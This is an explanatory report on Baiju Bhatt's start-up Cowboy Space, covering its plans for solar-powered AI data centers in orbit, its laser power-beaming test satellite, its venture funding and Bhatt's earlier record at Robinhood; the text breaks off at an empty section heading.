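# Baiju Bhatt, Cowboy Space and the investors behind its orbital AI data centers

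## What Cowboy Space is and how such a company is financed

Cowboy Space Corporation is an American start-up that plans to run data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in orbit and to launch them on its own rocket. An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that runs computer chips on solar power and sends the results to Earth. Baiju Bhatt, a cofounder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, started the company in 2024 as Aetherflux and is its chief executive. The company is based in San Carlos, California. In June 2026 it had about 45 employees, according to slides that its chief operating officer, Yaffe (2026), filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American satellites.

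As of December 2026, Cowboy Space has launched one satellite and no data center. The satellite, Reason-1, went up on a SpaceX rocket on October 1 to test power beaming, in this case sending energy by infrared laser to a receiver on the ground. It had not yet tried this at the end of October, as Woodburn reported in *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (2026). The company expected a first attempt within weeks and appears not to have published a result since. Its engineers have also built and tested the combustion chamber of a rocket engine, but not yet the whole engine.

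The rest of Cowboy Space's program is still a plan. A second satellite, Reason-2, is due in 2027 and will carry GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for training and running AI models. The company's rocket, Big Iron, is expected to fly for the first time in late 2028 (Wall 2026, *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*). After that, the company hopes to build Stampede, a constellation of up to 20,000 satellites, each with about one megawatt (one million watts) of computing. In June 2026 the FCC accepted the Stampede application for filing, which opens it to comments and objections but does not approve it (FCC 2026). In its slides, the company warns investors that developing a launch vehicle is "an inherently high-risk endeavor" and that its long-term business depends heavily on it.

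### Why put AI chips in orbit

The attraction of orbit is electricity from the sun. Low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly, extends to about 2,000 km above the ground. At the lower end, a satellite circles the planet in about an hour and a half. In an ordinary orbit, it spends roughly a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce nothing. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of that loss. It runs close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the sun is always to one side. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study for AI satellites, explains that the plane of this orbit stays perpendicular to the line from Earth to sun all year. The pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator keeps it aligned by turning the plane about one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around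 the sun.

Another design study, *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), estimates that satellites must orbit at about 1,600 km or higher to stay out of Earth's shadow all year. Cowboy Space has applied for 700 to 1,000 km, so its satellites would cross the shadow at some times of the year and would need to use batteries or pause computing. Even so, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground.

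Turyshev (2026), of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, argues in *Orbital Data Centers* that the limit for data centers on the ground is often how fast utilities can add lines, firm capacity and equipment where the load is, not how much energy is available over a year. The paper cites projections that the average load of US data centers will rise from about 20 gigawatts in 2023 to between 37 and 66 gigawatts in 2028. Stampede at full size would come to 20 gigawatts, about the average load of all US data centers combined in 2023.

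Cowboy Space says data centers wait five to seven years or more for a grid connection in major US markets, according to *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers* (2026). In its essay *the sun never sets*, IVP, one of the company's investors, gives five to eight years between buying the hardware and switching it on. Both have a financial interest in the answer. Forethought does not, and it still finds queues of up to five years in many US regions, so the problem is real. But it also reports that operators skip the queue by building their own gas turbines or solar plants beside the data center. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a site in Memphis into service in 122 days. Orbital data centers therefore have to outcompete off-grid data centers on the ground, which is harder than outcompeting those that wait for a grid connection.

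### Launch, heat and repair

Sunlight is free, but orbital data centers face three costs. The first is launch. A one-megawatt data center is small on Earth but would be a very large spacecraft. The International Space Station, the biggest power producer in orbit, averages about 100 kilowatts, a tenth of that, an MIT professor of astronautics told Michigan Public (2026). Turyshev calculates that a megawatt of computing needs about 5,600 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators, together more than a soccer field, and that the spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes. Forethought puts the current launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, so launching that mass would cost about $50 million to $90 million.

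Cowboy Space hopes to cut this bill by leaving the rocket's upper stage in orbit permanently and turning it into the data center. Most of a rocket's weight at liftoff is propellant, and a rocket can carry more if it drops empty tanks and heavy engines on the way up, so most rockets have two stages. The booster fires for the first few minutes and separates. It usually falls into the sea, though SpaceX lands its boosters and flies them again. The upper stage carries the payload the rest of the way to orbit and releases it. The stage, which includes tanks, an engine and several tonnes of metal, is then in orbit too, but has no further use. Operators normally steer it back into the atmosphere to burn up, or leave it in space as debris. SpaceX is trying to bring the upper stage of its Starship rocket back for reuse, but the heat shield has been a recurring obstacle.

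Heat is the second cost. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and on Earth moving air or water carries the heat away. A vacuum offers neither, so a satellite can only radiate. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *A* is the area, *T* the absolute temperature, *σ* a physical constant, and *ε* a number between 0 and 1 for how well the material radiates. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller. The space station's coolant leaves its radiators at about −40 °C. Chips can run with coolant at 20 to 40 °C, which is too warm for an air-conditioned crew cabin. Forethought estimates that running the loop at those temperatures sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat from each square meter of radiator.

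Weight matters as much as area. The station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so one megawatt would need about 77 tonnes of radiator, which is too heavy to be practical. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels could reach about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to a manageable level, below 6 tonnes. That estimate is based on calculations and ground tests of prototype panels. Nobody has yet flown such radiators at the size an orbital data center would need.

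The third cost comes from hardware failures, which nobody can go up and fix. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs at Meta, the owner of Facebook, had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. A technician can replace a failed card on the ground, but in orbit the chip is lost, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought derives a failure rate of 9 percent a year from Meta's experience. At that rate, a data center in orbit would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years. The true rate could be lower, since space has no dust or humidity, or higher, because of radiation. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* notes that radiation can flip bits in memory, lock up circuits and wear out components, and that chips built to withstand it perform well below the best AI chips. Cowboy Space has tested GPUs on the ground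 and plans to collect its first measurements from orbit with Reason-2.

### How venture capital works

A company with one test satellite and a rocket due in two years has little that would persuade a bank to lend to it. It pays its engineers with money from selling shares, mostly to venture capital firms. A venture capital firm raises a fund from large investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. The fund typically lasts about ten years, and the firm commonly keeps about 2 percent of it each year as a fee, plus 20 percent of any profit. A stake rarely pays anything until the young company lists on a stock exchange or a bigger company buys it.

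Start-ups sell their shares in rounds, starting with an early "seed" round and continuing with the Series A, the Series B and so on. The money from each round is supposed to last until the company has achieved something that justifies a higher share price. One investor, the lead, negotiates the terms, usually invests the most and often takes a seat on the board. Others then join on the same terms. Index Ventures, a firm with offices in London and San Francisco, led Cowboy Space's Series B, according to Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch*.

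The central number in a round is the valuation, the price the deal puts on the whole company. Suppose a start-up's founders own all 8 million of its shares and agree with an investor that the company is worth $80 million before any new money arrives. This pre-money valuation makes each share worth $10. The investor puts in $20 million and receives 2 million new shares. The company is now worth $100 million, its post-money valuation, and the investor owns 20 percent of its 10 million shares. In general, an investor's stake equals the investment divided by the post-money valuation.

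The start-up in this example then does well and raises $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $400 million. At $40 a share, the new investor gets 2.5 million shares, which brings the total to 12.5 million. The first investor still has 2 million shares, but they now make up only 16 percent of the company, and the founders' stake falls to 64 percent. Investors call this dilution. The first investor's shares are now worth $80 million on paper, four times what they cost.

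Cowboy Space raised $275 million at a post-money valuation of $2 billion, according to *Cowboy Raises $275M and Files for 20,000 Orbital Data Centers* (Warfield, 2026), so the investors in that round together bought just under 14 percent of the company. The valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. It is neither cash nor an offer for the whole business. The newest shares in a venture round also usually come with privileges that the older shares held by founders and staff lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price.

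A careful investor might back something as likely to fail as a new rocket because one very large success can more than cover a venture fund's losses. Suppose a $100 million fund makes 20 investments of $5 million each, ignoring fees. Ten of the companies fail, six return $5 million each, three return three times the investment, and one returns fifty times. The fund ends with $325 million, of which $250 million came from one company. Without that company's return, the fund would have lost $25 million. A venture investor can lose only the amount invested but can earn many times that amount, so a small chance of an enormous return may be worth more than a good chance of a modest one. An investment by a respected firm therefore shows that the firm thinks the payoff would be big enough if the plan worked, but it is only weak evidence that the firm expects the plan to work.

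The valuation at which a fund invests limits that payoff. A fund that invests at $2 billion and wants ten times its money needs the company to reach $20 billion, and more if later rounds dilute its stake. Later rounds are almost certain for a company that still has to develop a rocket.

### Timeline

The unveiling of Big Iron in October 2026 was an announcement of what Cowboy Space plans to build, not a funding round. The company's latest large round on record is its Series B, which came more than five months earlier.

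| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Bhatt leaves his job at Robinhood | Career |
| October 2024 | Bhatt announces Aetherflux, a company for beaming solar power from orbit to Earth | Company |
| April 2025 | Aetherflux raises a $50 million Series A | Funding |
| May 11, 2026 | Aetherflux becomes Cowboy Space and announces its $275 million Series B | Company and funding |
| October 1, 2026 | Reason-1 reaches orbit | Hardware |
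| October 26, 2026 | Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron | Product plan |

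## Bhatt's path from Robinhood to a space company, 2013 to 2024

Bhatt studied physics and worked in finance for more than a decade before entering the space industry. His parents moved from India to the United States while his mother was pregnant with him, so that his father could take a graduate degree in physics in Huntsville, Alabama. His father then became a research scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. In Via Satellite's *Baiju Bhatt on Aetherflux’s Vision to Build a Power Grid in Space* (2025), a podcast interview from late 2024, Bhatt remembers visiting his father's office as a child and seeing the wind tunnels. He expected to become a physicist too, according to Business Insider's *Robinhood's cofounder has joined the rapidly growing commercial space race* (2024).

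Bhatt earned a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in mathematics at Stanford, where he became friends with Vlad Tenev, another mathematics student. He then moved to New York and, with Tenev as his partner, started two finance companies: Celeris, which traded stocks at high speed by computer, and Chronos Research, which sold trading software to banks and hedge funds. Robinhood's *Board of Directors* page mentions both companies without naming them.

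Bhatt and Tenev founded Robinhood in 2013. In a 2024 farewell post reported by Banking Dive, Bhatt traced the idea to Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the power of banks. He and Tenev were co-chief executives until November 2020, when Tenev took over alone. Bhatt became chief creative officer in March 2021. Robinhood's filings list no executive post for him in the four months between, though he remained on the board.

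### Robinhood's record

Robinhood's app let people buy and sell stocks on a phone without paying a commission. In 2013 most online brokers charged less than ten dollars a trade, but even that was a serious cost on a $100 order, so the fee kept out people with little money. Robinhood instead earned much of its revenue from payment for order flow. It passed customers' orders to large trading firms, which paid for the orders because they could profit from the small gap between buying and selling prices.

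Robinhood says in its 2026 proxy statement to shareholders that it was the first US retail broker to offer commission-free stock trading with no minimum balance, and that the rest of the industry followed. Charles Schwab and other large brokers did cut their own stock commissions to zero in October 2019.

Robinhood listed on the Nasdaq in July 2021 at $38 a share, which valued it at about $32 billion. The shares fell on the first day and dropped below $7 within a year, as the pandemic trading boom faded. They have since recovered. Bhatt sold some in April 2026 at an average of $86.38, more than double the listing price, according to InsiderTrades' *Baiju Bhatt Sells 57,261 Shares of Robinhood Markets (NASDAQ:HOOD) Stock*. At the end of 2025 the company had 27 million active accounts holding $322 billion, according to Morningstar's *Robinhood Markets Inc*.

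Robinhood made most of its profit after Bhatt had left day-to-day work there. Robinhood's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) shows that in 2023, his last full year as an executive, the company had revenue of $1.87 billion and made a profit in only two of the four quarters. In 2024 it reported revenue of $2.95 billion and a profit of $1.41 billion. Bhatt can fairly claim a large part in inventing the product and finding its first millions of customers, but there is less evidence that he can run a company at a profit.

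Robinhood's worst public failure came on January 28, 2021. Small investors, many of whom had organized on the internet forum Reddit, had been driving up the share prices of GameStop, a struggling chain of video game stores, and several other companies whose shares became known as meme stocks. Stock trades then took two days to settle. Until they did, a clearing house stood between buyer and seller and required deposits from brokers in case one went bankrupt before paying. Brokers had to deposit more when their customers were buying more volatile shares. Tenev later testified to Congress that early on the morning of January 28, the clearing house told Robinhood it was about $3 billion short.

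Robinhood did not have the money. It reduced its exposure by letting customers sell GameStop and the other stocks but not buy them, and the clearing house lowered its demand to an amount the company could meet. With many small investors unable to buy, GameStop's shares fell 44 percent that day. Customers were furious, as were members of Congress from both parties.

The company then had to raise emergency capital. In February 2021 it issued two batches of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The first batch raised $2.53 billion, and its buyers also received the right to purchase more shares for up to ten years at $26.60, 30 percent below the July IPO price. The financing reduced the ownership stakes of existing shareholders, including Bhatt.

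In December 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Robinhood $65 million. It found that between 2015 and late 2018 the company had misled customers about payment for order flow and had failed to get them the best prices. The SEC calculated that the inferior prices cost customers $34.1 million more than they saved in commissions. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

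Six months later the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers, ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty at the time. FINRA said Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information, carelessly approved customers for options trading, and had outages. The worst outage, on March 2, 2020, locked customers out for a whole day while the market rose sharply. In 2022 New York's financial regulator fined Robinhood $30 million over weak controls in its cryptocurrency business. Shareholders also sued over the 2021 listing and named Bhatt among the defendants. A court dismissed their case and they appealed, according to Fintool's *Baiju Bhatt*.

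Bhatt had stepped down as co-chief executive two months before the GameStop restrictions, so Tenev made the decisions that day, although the company's small capital reserves were partly a result of their joint leadership. Bhatt was still co-chief executive during the March 2020 outage and all of the conduct that led to the SEC's fine. Those failures are also more relevant to a space company, because they concern reliability and whether a company describes its own business accurately.

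### The terms of the departure

Bhatt resigned as chief creative officer on March 21, 2024, to "pursue other entrepreneurial interests", in the company's words, and kept his seat on the board. Robinhood had paid each founder a salary of $34,248 a year, with no bonus and no new stock awards in 2023. The founders had also held awards totaling 35.5 million shares that depended on the share price reaching set targets. The board's pay committee cancelled those awards in 2023 at the founders' suggestion, which cut the company's reported costs by up to $50 million a quarter. After resigning, Bhatt moved to the standard pay for outside directors and received $264,006 for the rest of 2024, mostly in stock. This was nearly eight times his annual salary as an executive.

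Press accounts and the company's own publicity say Bhatt founded Aetherflux in 2024, but Robinhood's 2026 proxy statement dates his job as its founder and chief executive from October 2023, five months before he resigned. Bhatt told Business Insider that he settled on space after meetings in early 2024 with people working on power for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and after seeing how SpaceX's Starship was progressing. He may have set up the company before deciding what it would do. He named it after the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light traveled, and acknowledged that Einstein had disposed of the theory.

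Bhatt still appears to be on Robinhood's board in December 2026. Shareholders re-elected him on June 2, 2026, for a term that runs to the 2027 annual meeting, with 1.53 billion votes in favor and 4 million against, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Robinhood Markets Inc* (2026). Robinhood still listed him as a director in July. His re-election was assured because he and Tenev, who together control about 58 percent of the votes, have a written agreement to vote all their shares for each other. But Bhatt also received roughly 430 million votes from other shareholders, about 99 percent of the votes they cast, so they do not seem to mind that a director is running a rocket company.

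### The shareholding

The founders' power comes from Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share, compared with one for ordinary Class A stock. In April 2026 Bhatt controlled 61.1 million Class B shares and 32.0 percent of all votes. About 9.2 million of those shares belong to trusts and companies connected with Tenev, and Bhatt can vote them but has no financial interest in them. His own trusts and a family company hold the remaining 51.9 million, which are about 5.8 percent of Robinhood. When he left in March 2024 he owned 8 percent, according to a Forbes estimate in FinTech Futures' *Robinhood co-founder Baiju Bhatt departs to “pursue other entrepreneurial interests”*.

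The shares Bhatt still held in April 2026 were worth about $4.5 billion at the $86.38 a share he received that month. At the price on the day he resigned, they would have been worth $1.0 billion. That price, about $19 a share, is calculated from the value Robinhood put on stock it granted to a new director that day.

Bhatt's wealth let him start a space company without outside money. In October 2024, when Forbes put his fortune at about $1.7 billion, he told Business Insider that he was funding the project "completely" himself. Venture investors, including Tenev, joined later. Bhatt has also been selling modest amounts of Robinhood stock, with sales of $4.8 million in March 2026 and $4.9 million in April. The April sale followed a prearranged plan, which is meant to protect insiders from accusations of trading on confidential information.

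He could sell far more, but he would lose some control. When a founder sells a Class B share, it normally becomes an ordinary share with one vote instead of ten. The founders' agreement also gives each founder the first chance to make an offer for the other's Class B shares once the other has converted or transferred 20 million. Bhatt had converted or transferred about 13.2 million by April 2026. Selling the 6.8 million shares left before he reached that threshold would have raised almost $590 million before tax at that month's price, about twice what Cowboy Space raised in its Series B, although a sale that large could have pushed the price down.

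Even so, it is easier to start a space company with a fortune of this kind than to finish building one. Bhatt acknowledged in July 2025 that the original plan to beam power to Earth would take "hundreds of millions, if not billions" (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025, *How a Robinhood co-founder launched a space-lasers startup*, Semafor). A rocket program adds to the cost of that plan.

### Why space, by Bhatt's account

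Bhatt has given two kinds of reason for the move, both in interviews where he was also promoting the company. One is personal. He has called space his "lifelong calling" and Robinhood "a bit of a detour" from physics. He told Via Satellite that the new company was partly about "being a student again". When Edgecliffe-Johnson asked what he had learned at Robinhood, Bhatt replied that much of the appeal was that the work was different, and that people go from finance to space because they want a challenge. He said he was chasing the uncertainty of the early years, when he did not yet know whether an idea would work. His family history and degrees make his interest in physics credible, but they don't explain why he chose this business over another in the space industry.

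The other reason is Bhatt's theory that progress in space has been slow because the industry has had too few ways to make money. Most of its work falls into telecommunications, Earth imaging, defense and academic research. A new commercial use would create jobs, he argues, and the jobs would draw more students into aerospace and physics, which would speed up progress. He credits Robinhood with teaching him this, because customers kept surprising him with what they did once they could trade cheaply. SpaceX's Starlink internet service supports his argument, since it created a large market that had barely existed. But the argument only works if customers pay enough for the new use to cover its costs.

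Bhatt also says that Robinhood and his space company both took on problems where people had long understood the goal and lacked only a way to reach it. Academics had discussed what would happen if trading were free long before Robinhood existed, and engineers had proposed solar power from space in the 1970s. The comparison is loose, because Robinhood's obstacles were regulation, software and finding a source of revenue other than commissions. A space company faces those and also the weight, heat and launch costs described above, which a business model cannot remove.

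### Which skills carry over

When asked what carries over from Robinhood to his space company, Bhatt named team-building, recruiting, fundraising, communications, telling the company's story and setting clear goals. The list is reasonable, and he has evidence for most of it. Robinhood grew from two founders to a public company with thousands of employees, and a well-known founder with a large fortune will get meetings with investors that an unknown engineer would not. As Bhatt put it, "I've done this before. I've built a pretty big company." But a founder who tells a story well can also raise money long before there is much to show for it, and the SEC's case against Robinhood was that the company's account of itself left out how it made its money.

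Bhatt's experience with regulators may also help. Rocket launches, satellite orbits and laser beams all need official approval, and Bhatt said in 2024 that he was talking to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the FCC. He could also draw on Robinhood's chief legal officer, Daniel Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner who was on Aetherflux's advisory board in 2025, according to Robinhood. However, neither the FAA nor the FCC regulates brokers, and Robinhood's history of fines counts against its record with regulators.

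Bhatt's obvious gap is in engineering, since he had never built a rocket or a satellite. By 2013 he had worked at a financial firm for a couple of years and started two finance companies, but he had no comparable background when he entered aerospace. He nevertheless likens the two situations, telling Via Satellite that he and Tenev were "novices" in finance when they started Robinhood. Mistakes are also harder to recover from in aerospace. Robinhood lost a full day of trading in March 2020 and kept growing, because its engineers could repair the software and reopen the next morning. A rocket that fails usually destroys its payload, and the next attempt can be months away.

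In 2024, Bhatt planned to buy much of the hardware and hire people for the rest. Aetherflux had ten employees that October. It planned to put its own optics and control systems on a ready-made satellite from Apex, use lasers already on the market, and launch with SpaceX. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson the following summer that the approach was meant to avoid depending on any scientific breakthrough. Suppliers with experience in orbit would handle much of the work Bhatt had never done, most of which a company has to do itself if it builds its own rocket.

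## From beaming power to Earth to computing in orbit, 2024 to 2026

When Bhatt announced Aetherflux on October 9, 2024, he planned to sell electricity. SpaceNews reported at the time that small satellites in low Earth orbit would collect sunlight and send the energy to customers on the ground by infrared laser. The plan required no new rocket or AI chips. By May 2026 the company had a new name and a rocket program, and Bhatt was describing AI computing in orbit as its long-term business. The company still went ahead with the laser test.

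### How power beaming works

On each satellite, solar panels turn sunlight into electricity, which powers an infrared laser. Mirrors or lenses point the beam at a receiver on the ground, where photovoltaic cells turn the light back into electricity. The receiver resembles a solar farm but converts a larger share of the light it gets. Sunlight is a mix of wavelengths, and a solar cell converts only some of them well, whereas a laser emits a single wavelength that engineers can match to the cell. Landis (2025) puts the efficiency of a matched receiver at about 50 percent, more than twice that of a typical rooftop panel in sunlight.

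Low orbit makes a steady supply of power difficult. A satellite there moves at more than seven kilometers a second and crosses the sky in about ten minutes, so Aetherflux would have needed a constellation, with each satellite taking over from the last. The satellites would also lose sunlight for about a third of each orbit, so Aetherflux planned to equip them with batteries to keep beaming power in the dark, according to Undecided's *Why Space-Based Solar Isn't Entirely Stupid*.

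Engineers have studied solar power from space for more than half a century, and most of their designs avoid both problems by using a much higher orbit. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, a satellite stays over one spot on Earth and is in sunlight almost all the time. It would send its power down as microwaves, which pass through clouds, to a large field of antennas called a rectenna.

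The drawback is size. Any beam spreads as it travels, and the width *d* of the spot it makes on the ground is at least roughly

*d* = 2.44 *λL*/*D*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the transmitter. Many of these designs use microwaves with a wavelength of about 12 cm. From geostationary orbit, a transmitter one kilometer across would make a spot about 11 km wide. A 10-meter version, built first as a cheap test, would make a spot more than 1,000 km wide and deliver almost nothing to any one receiver. Near-infrared light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimeter. From 550 km up, optics 13 cm across can focus it on a spot 10 m wide, the size Aetherflux chose for its test.

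Bhatt's case against the older designs follows from this. He told SpaceNews that nobody had built one because the design is "not one that you can iterate on", and added, "It's all or nothing." An infrared laser, he said, is "something that you can actually make on an arbitrarily small spacecraft". TBPN Digest's *Baiju Bhatt left Robinhood to build a space-based solar power grid* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 interview in which he described the microwave satellites as one to five kilometers across and said he preferred missions small enough for someone to fund. He overstates the point slightly, because engineers can test parts of a microwave system on a small scale. Caltech researchers flew a small transmitter in 2023 and detected its signal on a rooftop in Pasadena. But they could not have sold any power from it, which matters to a company that needs revenue or investors before it can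 build the next version.

Aetherflux gave up reliability in return. Near-infrared light does not get through clouds, as ISS Tracker's *Overview Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power* notes of a similar laser from a rival, Overview Energy. Overview plans to spread receivers over many places so that at least one is likely to have clear sky. This might work for a customer who can receive power anywhere on a large grid, but it does not help a single remote base under cloud, which was the customer Aetherflux had in mind.

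### NASA's cost study and the first customers

Nine months before Bhatt's announcement, NASA's Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy published a skeptical study of solar power from space. The office examined two geostationary designs, each meant to deliver two gigawatts to the grid by 2050, and estimated that their electricity would cost 61 cents and $1.59 per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2 to 5 cents for renewable power on the ground. Launch accounted for most of the expense. NASA also found that the designs could become competitive if launches got much cheaper, the hardware lasted longer and several other assumptions proved favorable at the same time.

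Supporters of the technology criticized the study and began their own, led by John Mankins. He said SpaceX's Starship could cut launch costs by as much as 99 percent and that about 60 Starship flights could put up one geostationary system.

Bhatt told SpaceNews that he found NASA's study "informative" but that it dealt mostly with very large systems. "It doesn't tell you that much about how to get started," he said. That is a fair point about what to build first, but starting small doesn't solve the cost problem. Small satellites also need panels, lasers and launches for every kilowatt. They spend most of each orbit over oceans and other places with no receiver, so each one would sell power for less of the day than a geostationary satellite could.

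Bhatt planned to address the cost problem by starting with customers who already pay far more than the grid price. Aetherflux first targeted the military, particularly forward operating bases, which are temporary outposts near a conflict. These bases run on diesel generators, and trucks or aircraft have to bring in the fuel, sometimes under fire. In a 2007 report, the Pentagon's National Security Space Office had recommended the same use and estimated that power at forward bases cost more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour, which is above the lower of NASA's two estimates. The government did not act on the recommendations, and Bhatt said he had not heard of the report.

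By April 2025 Aetherflux had added disaster relief to its list of uses, according to Reim's *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo*. The Defense Department also awarded the company money to test power transmission from low Earth orbit, SpaceNews reported in *Space-based solar power startup Aetherflux enters orbital data center race*. The award is better evidence of interest than the company's own statements, but it funds an experiment rather than a purchase of power.

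### What one kilowatt from orbit can show

Aetherflux planned to transmit about one kilowatt to a spot 10 m across, an area of about 79 square meters. The light would average about 13 watts per square meter, a little over 1 percent of full sunlight at ground level (about 1,000 watts per square meter).

A one-square-meter receiver that is 50 percent efficient would produce about 6 watts, enough for an LED bulb. If the company covered the entire spot with cells, it would get 500 watts. If the satellite could hold the beam on the site for five minutes of a pass, that larger receiver would collect about 42 watt-hours, or roughly three phone charges.

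Those figures are more an upper limit than a forecast, because they assume that a full kilowatt of light reaches the ground. SpaceNews called the spacecraft "kilowatt-class", which might refer to its electrical power. If so, the light on the ground would be half as strong or less, because a laser typically loses around half its electricity as heat. In May 2026 the company was still settling the specifications, and Bhatt called the satellite "a subscale technology demonstrator".

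A useful service would need much more. Making a 10-meter spot as bright as full sunlight takes about 79 kilowatts of laser light. If the laser turned half its electricity into light, the satellite would have to generate nearly 160 kilowatts, more than the International Space Station generates on average. The company could instead use a weaker beam and a bigger field of cells, but a base with room for a big field can use solar panels and batteries there.

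Others had already shown that lasers can carry power. The US Naval Research Laboratory put an experiment on the space station in March 2023 that became the first successful case of laser power beaming in space, according to *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days* (Hamisevicz, 2023). The beam stayed inside the experiment's hardware. In November 2025 the Florida start-up Star Catcher said it had delivered 1.1 kilowatts of electrical power to off-the-shelf solar panels more than a kilometer away (Reim, *Star Catcher Demos Laser Power Beaming 1.1 kW*). That test took place on the ground, between two fixed points.

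Aetherflux's test adds distance and motion. From 550 km away, the satellite has to aim to about a thousandth of a degree to keep the beam within 10 m while it crosses the sky. If the receiver picks up the expected power, the company will have shown that its laser survives launch and vacuum, that its tracking works and that the atmosphere does not spoil the beam on a clear day. It would still have to show that one satellite can hand over to another, that batteries can keep the service running in the Earth's shadow and that anyone can sell the power at a profit. The company would also learn little about the hardest parts of an orbital data center, because a one-kilowatt satellite has very little heat to get rid of.

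### Reason-1's route to orbit

In October 2024, Bhatt expected to launch the test mission by early 2026. He estimated his own funding to be "in the ten-millionish range" and thought it would last the company through that mission. He described the strategy as "crawl, walk, run", with the test as the crawl and a crude commercial service for a few customers as the walk.

The date then moved several times. In January 2026 Bhatt said the first satellite was in assembly and that two demonstration satellites would fly that summer. He planned to show the beaming to the public at an event that TBPN Digest describes as a cross between a scientific conference and a desert gathering. In May the company promised a single satellite "later this year". SpaceX launched Reason-1 on October 1, 2026, on Transporter-18, a flight shared by many small satellites. The company was at least six months late, a short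 delay for a first spacecraft, and flew one satellite instead of the two it had planned in January.

Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer, told Woodburn in late October that the checks so far had turned up "zero red flags". As of early December, nine weeks after launch, the company does not appear to have announced a beaming attempt. New satellites often need months of checks before they start their main work, so the silence is only weak evidence of trouble. But nobody outside the company can yet confirm that Reason-1 has delivered power to the ground.

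### Galactic Brain and the new name

The company had not yet launched Reason-1 when it announced a second use for its satellites. On December 9, 2025, Aetherflux (2025) said it would launch an orbital data center satellite in the first quarter of 2027 and follow it with a constellation, in a project named Galactic Brain. Bhatt said the project "puts the sunlight next to the silicon and skips the power grid entirely". The satellites would use laser links to pass data to each other and to relay networks, so that customers could reach them at any time.

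At that point the company presented computing as an extension of power beaming. A spokesperson told SpaceNews that the two were "two sides of the same coin" and that the laser, aiming and power-management work would serve both. The company called its beaming technology "foundational" to the data center plan, according to Dinner (2025), in *Startup announces 'Galactic Brain' project to put AI data centers in orbit*. It still expected beamed power to be "dramatically more reliable" than solar power on the ground, although clouds can block the beam. However, the company's standard self-description in the December press release already listed AI computing before power delivery.

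In the January interview, Bhatt proposed a satellite with 10 to 20 kilowatts of power and 8 to 10 linked GPUs, enough to host an AI model and answer users' requests. This work, known as inference, can run on a small group of chips. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and Bhatt said that connecting 100,000 GPUs in orbit remained an unsolved problem. He still named the Defense Department as the main early customer for beamed power, but the company now saw orbital data centers as its largest long-term market.

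On May 11, 2026, the company changed its name and said it would build a rocket whose upper stage would become a one-megawatt data center, with 50 to 100 times the power of the satellite Bhatt had described four months earlier. Bhatt told SpaceNews in *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets with orbital data center upper stages* that the beaming test was now "a building block" and that the long-term focus was on using the power in orbit. The company had changed its business twice in five months, giving a separate reason each time. It went from selling power to selling computing in December, and from buying launches to building its own rocket in May.

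### The case for using the power in orbit

The company argues that computing in orbit avoids the losses of sending power to the ground. Suppose a satellite's panels produce 1,000 watts. A laser that is 50 percent efficient sends out 500 watts of light. If all of it reaches a receiver with the 50 percent efficiency Landis gives, the customer gets 250 watts, or nothing on a cloudy day. A chip on the satellite can use nearly all of the 1,000 watts, apart from what the satellite needs to run itself. The chip's results still have to be sent down, but sending text or data takes very little power.

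The choice of orbit strengthens this argument. By January 2026 Bhatt was describing satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, which pass over most places only around local sunrise and sunset. A desert base could therefore draw power from them for a while each morning and evening, but not at midnight, when its own solar panels produce no power. To cover the night, Aetherflux would need satellites in other orbits, which would pass through Earth's shadow and need batteries. An orbital data center avoids this problem because its chips travel with the panels and customers can reach them through relay satellites.

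Computing in orbit is much better than beaming power to Earth on engineering grounds, but that does not explain when Bhatt changed his plan. Lasers, receivers and orbits had the same limits in October 2024, when he chose to sell electricity and did not mention data centers to SpaceNews.

Bhatt attributes the timing to growing demand for energy, saying in Forbes' *Why Tech Billionaires Are Betting Big On Data Centers In Space* (2025) that "the light bulb went off" that year about how fast humanity's need for it was growing. AI companies were short of power in 2025, as the queues for grid connections show, and electricity for AI was a much larger market than electricity for remote bases.

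### The launch shortage

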